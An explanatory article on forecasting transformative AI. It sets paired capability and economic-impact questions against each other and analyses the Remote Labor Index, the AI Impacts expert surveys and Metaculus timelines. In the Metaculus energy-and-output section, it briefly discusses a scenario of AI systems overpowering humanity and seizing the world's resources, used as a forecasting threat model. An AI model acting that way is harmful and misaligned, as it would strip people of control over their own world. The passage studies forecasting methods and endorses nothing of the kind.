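# Paired capability and impact questions for tracking transformative AI

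## Why capability and economic impact need separate questions

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments, investors and researchers collect forecasts of when it might arrive. A forecast is of little use unless somebody can later mark it right or wrong, so forecasters work with forecasting questions, each of which names an event or a quantity, a deadline, and criteria for settling the answer. Settling the answer is called resolution. Forecasters can resolve "Will the US unemployment rate for December 2027, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes it, exceed 6%?" but not "Will AI transform the economy soon?", because the second question has no specific deadline or criteria.

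That precision requires a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest, because no statistical office measures "transformation" directly. The choice of proxy can shift the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, discusses this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. "Reaching AGI" has no clear test, so forecasting platforms substitute narrower criteria that someone can verify. Those criteria are easier to meet than AGI itself, so the forecast dates are probably too early.

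Proxies for transformative AI measure either capability or economic impact. A capability question resolves on what an AI system has demonstrably done, whether or not anyone uses it. An impact question resolves on uptake, meaning how much people use and pay for AI, or on the effects of that use, such as changes in output, productivity, jobs or wages. Paired questions are a capability question and an impact question about the same development. Forecasters answer and resolve the two separately. The lag is the time between a demonstrated capability and a stated level of uptake or economic effect.

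### Two ways to define transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" has involved both capability and impact from the start. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave two definitions for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. The short definition is about impact and describes AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a detailed definition, under which AI counts as transformative if it fits any of three descriptions.

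One of the three descriptions in Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI covers systems able to perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers. This is a test of capability, because a system could pass it before any employer bought it. Another covers AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of a historic transition, so the transition has to happen. The third combines capability and impact. Systems must be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology must also drive the transition. Karnofsky noted that systems able to do such research unaided might never do it that way, since people could get further by working with them. He also wrote that neither the detailed definition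 nor his short one strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one.

The difference matters for scoring his forecast. Using the detailed definition, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. His colleague Muehlhauser later explained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers imagined far too small a change, something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. In a footnote, he added that the organization did not necessarily expect effects of the intended size by the forecast date, but thought there was a decent chance they would be more or less locked in by then. World output in 2036 is therefore the wrong measure for settling the forecast.

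Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often define transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or by the automation of a substantial share of cognitive labor. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, so the growth threshold means about 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. National accounts could show whether growth had reached that rate, but not whether AI was the cause. AI might also transform society while growth stayed near 3%. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, distinguishes transformative AI, whose definition emphasizes the scale and speed of change, from AGI, whose definition emphasizes versatility. If a question asks only about "advanced AI", two people may well interpret it differently.

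### Three stages, and two forecasts that do not conflict

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from laboratory to economy into three stages. The first, capability existence, is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second, operational deployment, is when widely used products or workflows include that ability but broad effects have not yet appeared. The third, the onset of societal transformation, is when AI begins to have measurable effects on a significant scale on productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics.

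Suppose a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right, because the researcher has dated a capability and the economist has dated an effect. The two could agree on every fact and both expect a fifteen-year lag, or they could disagree a great deal, but nobody can tell which until each has answered the other's question. People also disagree about how long such lags last. Factory electrification took decades to show up in productivity, while software can spread much faster.

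Capability questions match the earliest stage only approximately. A company may hold a system back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons, and controlled tests are better at establishing narrow skills than broad ones. A capability question can date only the public demonstration of an ability, which may come some time after the ability itself.

### A ladder of measures

Several measures lie between a test score and a national statistic, each closer to the economy than the last. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of scored tasks, into a single scale. The research group Epoch AI runs the index and gave the latest record in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on November 11, 2026. The Remote Labor Index is a step closer to the economy. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from real freelance projects.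 The newest top score comes from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the release page for the AI company Anthropic's current models.

The middle of the ladder is uptake. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives adoption figures, and Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) takes revenue figures from the company's securities filing. The top of the ladder is effects on the whole economy. Economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) assesses productivity, and HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) gives the latest unemployment rate.

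| Measure | What it counts | Recent reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Performance across many benchmarks | 174 in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2) | Epoch AI |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a professional | 41.3% in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2); 2.5% in October 2025 | Anthropic; Mazeika and colleagues |
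| Adoption | Share of people who use generative AI | About 53% within three years of its mass-market launch; 28.3% in the United States | Stanford HAI |
| Lab revenue | What customers pay an AI company | $17 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026; $1.4 billion a year earlier | Fortune |
| Productivity | Output per hour of work | Signs of gains from AI "debatable and not large" in November 2026 | Furman |
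| Unemployment | Share of the US labor force out of work and looking for it | 4.0% in November 2026 | HRD America |

AI revenue, adoption and productivity effects do not move together. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, yet Furman still found little sign of AI in productivity. "Impact" is therefore too vague a term for a forecasting question, and even "uptake" needs a precise definition. Stanford HAI found that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, but that the use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, was in the single digits in nearly every business function. A question about "business adoption" could resolve differently depending on whether it counts any use of AI or only the use of agents.

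Revenue is also an incomplete measure of impact, because most generative AI tools are free or nearly free and many people pay nothing. Stanford HAI estimated that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, and none of that surplus appears in a lab's accounts.

### Why the Remote Labor Index measures no uptake

The Remote Labor Index measures AI capability, but it is easy to mistake for an economic statistic because its projects all began as paid work. Mazeika and colleagues recruited freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, and bought samples of their past work. After filtering, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The median project had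 taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Manus, the best agent at launch, scored 2.5%. Evaluators rejected many submissions for basic faults, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

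The index measures capability, even when it expresses results in dollars. Evaluators judge the work from the point of view of a reasonable client, but nobody buys it. Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", which adds up the original prices of the projects an agent completes. Manus scored $1,720 out of a possible $143,991 on that measure. This is about 1.2% of the total value, half the automation rate, so the projects Manus completed were cheaper than average.

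A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to judge, such as search-engine optimization. The projects they included cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They note that AI could get a perfect score and still do worse than people on the work they excluded.

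Whether an AI agent is worth using also depends on what each attempt costs. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5, using a considerably richer set-up than at launch. Agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that critiqued the work until it was satisfactory or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was up to $150 per project. On a project at the median price of $200, a client who tried the model first and hired a freelancer if it failed would save about $32 in fees on average, but would spend up to $150 on the attempt, plus time checking the work. At a success rate of 41.3%, the average saving would be about $83. By this crude arithmetic, a capability can grow more than sixfold in months and still not be worth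 buying for many jobs.

Evidence on what clients do has to come from other sources, such as OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 joint study with Upwork that examined demand on the marketplace. The study found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, that clients were combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. A forecaster who had seen only the automation rate might have guessed that budgets would shrink.

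### The misreadings that a pair prevents

Benchmark scores don't measure economic impact, though people who follow AI closely are prone to infer it from them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. These results are remarkable, but they don't show how many people use the model or what for. The ARC-AGI-3 score can also rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, however much uptake grows.

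Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmark scores rise faster than economic effects. Benchmarks often compare new models with older models rather than with people, and they tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. To test something closer to real work, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models some of Epoch AI's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and neither met the standard for an employee. Some of the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects therefore arises before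 adoption becomes a factor.

The opposite mistake is to infer weak capability from calm macroeconomic data. In November 2026, Anthropic released a model that, in testing, had taken 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. US unemployment was 4.0% that month, and nobody could have inferred the model's ability from the jobs report.

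Aggregate data can hide economic effects that have already occurred. Stanford HAI found no large-scale job losses in overall employment data, yet employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from 2024. If AI removes a fifth of the jobs in an occupation that holds 1% of the labor force, and half of those workers soon find other jobs, the national unemployment rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point. That rise is hard to detect in the monthly figures, even though the loss is severe for the occupation. Productivity poses the same difficulty. Stanford HAI cites studies with gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, but describes the economy-wide evidence as early and mixed.

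### An invented pair

Here is what a pair might look like for the freelance market. Both questions are made up for illustration.

The capability question is whether any AI agent will reach an automation rate of 75% or more on the Remote Labor Index by December 31, 2027. The source is the Center for AI Safety's public leaderboard as it stands on January 31, 2028. Only scores from human evaluators with a budget of $200 or less per project count. If the center stops publishing scores before any agent qualifies, the question is void.

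The impact question is whether Upwork's gross services volume, the total clients spend through its marketplace, will be at least 25% lower in 2028 than in 2026. It will be resolved using the company's annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as available on March 31, 2029. If Upwork no longer publishes the figure, the question is void.

The capability question requires human evaluators because an automated judge can give different results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it on earlier models, and then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. A question that didn't specify the judge could therefore resolve either way on the same work. The budget limit keeps the capability affordable for an ordinary client, and the extra year on the impact question gives clients some time to react.

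If both questions resolve yes, the result is consistent with a short lag in this market, roughly a year. It does not prove that AI caused the fall, because economic series also move for other reasons, such as recessions, interest rates and, in this case, competition from other marketplaces.

If the answer is yes on capability and no on impact, agents can do most of the projects but spending has not dropped by a quarter. Spending may take a long time to fall because clients distrust the output or have not yet changed their habits. It may also never fall, if cheaper work leads clients to commission more of it, which the larger budgets in the OpenAI and Upwork study make plausible. In either case, a steady market would not prove that the agents were weak.

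The reverse, a no on capability and a yes on impact, would be the most awkward result. It would mean that spending had collapsed even though agents still failed more than a quarter of the projects. Clients might be using AI to do part of each job themselves, which the index does not test, or the cause might have nothing to do with AI. The right response would be to look for a better proxy.

If both questions resolve no, agents have progressed more slowly than the threshold required and the market has held up. This is evidence about the pace of capability, but not about the length of the lag between capability and economic impact, because agents never reached the threshold from which the lag is measured.

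Two separate probabilities do not fully determine the probabilities of these four outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to the capability question and 30% to the impact question. The chance that both resolve yes could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, so the chance of the impact given the capability could be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%. Narrowing that range requires a conditional forecast of how likely the fall in spending is if agents reach 75%.

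## The AI Impacts surveys: machines that can do every task and the automation of every job

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers as a group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do, and both came with an instruction to disregard adoption. The 69 years between the dates therefore don't measure the lag between capability and economic change, even though the 2116 date sounds like a forecast of economic change. The two capability forecasts are hard to reconcile, and neither is a forecast of when employers would use the machines.

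The forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the survey's term for machines that can do every task. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is its term for the point at which every occupation can be automated.

### How the surveys work

Grace's team surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016, 21% of those contacted. All of them had published at one of two machine-learning conferences. The team surveyed researchers from the same two conferences in 2022 and got 738 responses, then expanded to six venues in October 2023 and got 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart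 and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results as a preprint, and a journal version covering both 2022 and 2023 followed in October 2025.

The response rate in 2023 was 15%, so the results could be skewed by who chose to answer. The team kept the invitation vague about the topic and offered $50, to avoid attracting only people with strong views. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace notes that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and tended to expect HLMI sooner. A representative sample might therefore have given somewhat earlier dates.

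Each respondent saw a random part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 others answered the FAOL question. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the two sets of answers must come from the questions and not from differences between the two groups. But nobody answered both questions, so the difference is not any respondent's own estimate of the lag.

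Respondents were also randomly split between two question formats. Half gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed years). For HLMI the longest period was 40 years, because of a mistake in an early survey that the team kept for consistency. The fixed-years format reliably produces later dates, although the two formats should give the same results. In 2023, HLMI reached a 50% chance of being feasible in 34 years in the fixed-years format and 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format. Grace's team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally.

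To combine the answers, the team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability that the milestone will be reached by any future year. The team then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%. People usually call this date the median, though it is not the middle respondent's answer. If one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2060 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2060, although neither researcher gave it a 50% chance by then.

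### Feasibility, not adoption

HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The questionnaire explains that this means that, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work.

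Both questions also include instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

FAOL is therefore a milestone of capability, not adoption. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply, but every employer went on hiring people out of habit, loyalty or legal caution, FAOL would have arrived with no change in employment. The condition that machines be cheaper is economic, but it concerns only cost, and it applies equally to HLMI. Both milestones belong to the first of the three stages from laboratory to economy, and FAOL could arrive even before that stage, since a machine that "could be built" need not exist yet.

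In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues wrongly write that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The mistake is easy to make because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to an economy, and the first paper on the surveys introduced FAOL as a question that "emphasized consequences for employment". The instruction about adoption is also easy to miss, because it comes with the definition of a single automatable occupation, one step before the definition of FAOL. AI Impacts' web page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the instruction for HLMI but quotes only the last step for FAOL, which leaves the instruction out.

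### The dates

The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues gives these dates for all three surveys:

| Survey | People asked about HLMI / FAOL | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

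Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, so the gap between them shrank by 35 years, or a third, in little over a year. Neither question was about adoption, so the surveys are not evidence that researchers expected a shorter adoption lag.

The gap also depends heavily on the probability chosen. In the 2023 survey, it was only ten years at the 10% level. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recomputed the curves by the original method and found that the 80% level was reached in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for FAOL, a gap of 733 years.

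A date like 2843 owes a lot to the fitted curves, since the fixed-years format stopped at 50 years. It is fair to ask whether the whole gap is a product of the statistics. It isn't. Adamczewski also published the raw answers from 2023, before any fitting or averaging, and the gap is there in both formats:

| Middle respondent's answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
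| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The most striking difference is in the last row, where the FAOL group had ten more years and still gave a fifth of the other group's probability. Adamczewski also replaced the gamma distribution, which often cannot pass through all three of a person's points, with curves that can. The overall result hardly changed.

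### Why the answers differ

The gap is large and in the wrong direction. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do the tasks that make up any occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. FAOL's condition that machines "could be built" is also, if anything, easier to meet. Grace's team called the two questions "logically similar" in 2017, and in every survey since it has found FAOL forecast for more than sixty years after HLMI.

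The two answers can be reconciled if an occupation is more than the sum of its tasks. A respondent may think of a task as something short and self-contained, such as drafting a contract, and of an occupation as all such tasks plus deciding what needs doing, dealing with surprises and answering for the result. Machines could then do every task and still not be able to do the job. This view of AI is reasonable, but it fits the survey's wording poorly, because deciding what needs doing is also a task and the HLMI question covers every task.

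The 2016 survey has some evidence that the word "occupation" matters even when only one job is involved. Respondents who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away but the automation of AI research, their own occupation, almost 124 years away. Among those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so these answers conflict in the same way as the headline dates. The requirement that all occupations be automatable cannot explain this conflict, since the question about AI research covers a single job. The group that had studied in Asia also put FAOL, at 104 years, before the automation of AI researchers, which is impossible if AI researcher is an occupation. These regional figures come from small numbers of respondents, so the exact dates deserve little weight.

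Question order could also explain why the FAOL dates are later. Before they reached the FAOL question, respondents forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and forecast a date for it. Someone who has just dated the hardest job they can think of is unlikely to give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI group did not do this exercise and may not have thought of the hard cases. If so, the exercise may have made the FAOL answers more considered, or it may have made them too late by drawing attention to obstacles. It is impossible to tell which from the surveys, because everyone who was asked the FAOL question did the exercise first.

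The HLMI question told respondents to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption", but the FAOL question did not. People who feared a war or a collapse of research might therefore have given later dates for FAOL. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot be the main reason for the gap. In the fixed-years format, the average probability within ten years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. For fear of disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to see about a two-thirds chance of a disruption within ten years severe enough to stop AI from reaching the required capability. Their other answers were much less pessimistic. For instance, the median probability they gave to AI causing human extinction or something comparable was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Disruption is broader than extinction, though, so the difference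 in assumptions may still have had some effect.

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues raise two more possibilities, based on their experience testing the questions. One is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". The survey's other results give little support to this idea. Respondents expected machines to be able to fold laundry within ten years and wire a new house within 17, both long before 2116. They also seem to think that the hardest jobs to automate are mostly ones like their own. When they named occupations likely to be among the last automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, the sciences, with 77, and healthcare, much of which is physical, with 56.

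The other possibility is that some respondents thought FAOL required adoption, despite the instruction. This would partly support the reading in the RAND review, but only as a guess about what respondents had in mind. Nobody knows how many made this mistake. If only some did, the 2116 date mixes forecasts of feasibility with forecasts of adoption in unknown proportions, so it still can't be used to measure the lag.

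Grace's team does not choose among these explanations. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeat the preprint's conclusion: "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." To the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, they write, the difference would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that people answer the same question differently when its wording changes. This is probably the best explanation, and the most likely causes are question order and the idea of an "occupation". An experiment could test it by giving the FAOL question to some people without the preceding exercise, and to others with the assumption of no disruption.

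It is also unclear which date is closer to what researchers believe. For its one independent check, the team asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, then extended that rate forward. The median projection for 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area of AI, and automating every occupation would require much more.

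Adamczewski argues that since the two questions have nearly the same meaning, analysts should pool the answers. His pooled estimate, which also uses a different method of averaging, reaches 50% in 2073. He worries that two dates let readers pick the one they like, and he found some sign of this in a small sample of 20 articles that cite the preprint. Seven reported at least one of the dates, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Pooling prevents that kind of selection and correctly treats FAOL as a capability forecast, but a single date hides how unstable the underlying opinions are. Opinions on FAOL are also sharply divided. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. With such a split, a modest shift between the two groups can move the 50% date by decades, which may partly explain why FAOL moved so much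 further than HLMI between 2022 and 2023.

### How old the forecasts are

The dates record what AI researchers believed in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Those beliefs can change quickly. The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon". When Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one they could cite.

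Newer forecasts come from other people and use other definitions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence" among participants in its 2025 forecasting survey. This milestone shares the initials HLMI with the AI Impacts one, but it means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, so it leaves out physical work and has no condition about cost. Both differences make it easier to reach. The participants were also forecasters with what the organizers call fairly aggressive timelines, not a sample of conference authors. The 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 therefore overstates how far opinion has moved, by an unknown amount. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters also revised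 its timelines in the spring.

### What an adoption question would have needed

Turning FAOL into an impact question would have required Grace's team to replace "could be built" with a statement about use. One version, invented here for illustration, is "In what year will machines, unaided, do at least 90% of the work that people did for pay in 2023?" The threshold is below 100% because otherwise a single occupation that stayed human, perhaps by law, would keep the milestone from ever being reached. The question would also have to cover jury members and others for whom being human is part of the job, because a preference for human workers slows adoption.

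Resolution would be harder because statistical agencies count the hours people work but have no comparable series for machines. A resolvable question might use the fall in paid human hours in occupations that existed in 2023 as a proxy, though those hours could also fall for reasons other than AI.

The same people would then have to answer both the adoption question and the HLMI question, in the same format and under the same assumption about disruption, with the order randomized. Each person's answers would give an expected lag between HLMI and adoption, or at least a consistent pair of probabilities. If separate groups answer the two questions, the difference between their forecasts includes any effect of the wording, which can be mistaken for the effect of economic factors.

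One question in the surveys links HLMI to its consequences. Some respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and estimated the probability that it would then dramatically speed up global technological progress, for example tenfold. The median answer in each of 2016, 2022 and 2023 was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. The question concerns technological progress rather than jobs, and a tenfold speed-up would be hard to measure. But respondents were considering the delay between a capability and its effects, and most of them put it well below 69 years.

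## Metaculus: test batteries, growth thresholds and the Labor Automation Hub

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimated when machines could do people's work, but not when employers would use them. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform open to anyone, has questions about both capability and impact. Its users predict when an AI system will pass a set of tests, when world output or energy use will rise sharply, and, since April 2026, how many Americans will have jobs. The platform rarely links the two kinds of question, and where their forecasts can be compared, they often conflict.

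Metaculus publishes a community prediction, the median of individual forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus is not a market, and its forecasters stake no money. Each range below runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

### Two batteries of tests

Anthony Aguirre (2020), a co-founder of Metaculus, set four tests in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A companion question on "general AI" has four harder ones, which the prediction site Manifold copied for a market of its own, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*

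| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject of the MMLU benchmark, and 90% on average |
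| Problem solving | A 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, on the first attempt |
| Action | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions |

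In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest based on that idea. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, and MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Both Metaculus questions are about capability. Each requires a single system to pass all four tests in its column and to be unified enough to explain, for instance, its answer to an SAT problem.

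Metaculus still listed both questions as open in late October 2026. Their medians have moved oddly since mid-2025. The table combines Metaculus' figures for June 2025, October 2025 and October 2026 with a March 2026 copy of the general AI question kept by Longterm Wiki.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | February 7, 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
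| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | September 3, 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 8, 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

In the year to October 2026, the forecast date for general AI came more than two and a half years closer. The date for the easier battery moved by six weeks and was still seven months later than in June 2025.

The easier battery now depends on whether anybody bothers to run it, which is a more likely reason than slow progress in AI. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that counted three of the four tests as passed. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

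That count is open to dispute because it relies on three different models and the question requires a single one. A newer model could presumably do whatever its predecessors did, but someone would have to demonstrate it. Outsiders also can't check how many SAT exams a company's training data contained. Even the Turing test may be slow to settle. Metaculus's separate question on it, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed but was still unresolved in December 2024. Companies also have no financial incentive to have their best models complete all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

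The range for weakly general AI also began on September 23, 2026, about a month before the forecast was made. Some forecasters may have left old predictions in place, and others may think that a qualifying system already exists and that Metaculus will eventually backdate the resolution. In either case, the median no longer measures how capable AI is.

The general AI question has a different weakness, which is that its criteria may not match economic impact. Current models will probably pass its two written tests before long, so the date depends mostly on when a robot can assemble a model car and on how well determined judges can tell a machine from a person. A system that did all the world's office work but couldn't build the car would transform the economy without meeting the criteria. Another system could pass every test and still be too expensive to use. Traders in a tiny Manifold market,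 *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that a system could meet the criteria and still not deserve to be called AGI.

### Energy and output

Metaculus also has questions that ignore tests and look for a sudden change in the size of the economy. In Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%...* (2020), forecasters date the first year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous record. Matthew Barnett, who has written many of the platform's AI questions, applied the same threshold to energy in *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?*

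Comparing output with its record, and not just with the year before, excludes rebounds. If output fell by 40% and then grew by 35%, it would still be 19% below its old peak. Ordinary growth can't meet the condition either. Energy use has to rise by 30% in about one year, which would take more than 13 years at 2% a year.

Barnett's question uses energy because output could be misleading in the worst case, where AI systems overpower humanity and take the world's resources for their own ends. GDP measures the goods and services that an economy produces, mostly for people, so it might collapse even as machines rapidly built factories and data centers. Energy use would still rise sharply because those machines would need power. The energy question should therefore also cover transformations that the output question is likely to miss because the human economy has collapsed.

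The difference between the two forecasts was meant to show how likely a forecaster thinks an AI takeover is. Someone who gives the energy leap a 40% chance by 2060 and the output leap 30% would, on this reasoning, be putting about 10% on a takeover. The method misses any takeover that doesn't require a large industrial build-up. It also weakens the incentive to forecast accurately, because there may be nobody left to award points after a takeover.

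In practice, forecasters expect the energy leap later than the output leap, although it would come earlier if energy captured every transformation that output does, plus takeovers. In October 2025 the median for the output leap was January 2055, with a range from December 2035 to 2123. The median for the energy leap was August 2073, with a range from April 2038 to 2175.

Forecasters probably think output could grow by 30% in a year without energy use doing the same, because software and scientific ideas add a lot of value while using little power, and machines keep getting more efficient. That possibility delays the forecast date for energy more than the possibility of a takeover brings it forward. To isolate the takeover risk, Metaculus would have to ask directly for the probability that energy use leaps without output leaping too.

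The energy forecast also rests on few people. In December 2024, the combined forecast of 39 forecasters had a median of August 2082 and put a 24.5% probability on dates after 2200. Ten months later, with 40 forecasters, the median was nine years earlier.

Neither threshold question mentions AI, so the dates don't estimate how long growth will take to follow a breakthrough. A few other Metaculus questions do link the two. *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world...* (2021) sets a slightly lower threshold, output 25% above its previous record. Its median was 4.2 years after AGI in March 2025 and 3.4 years in October 2025. Yet that October, the medians of the separate questions on general AI and the output leap were more than 21 years apart.

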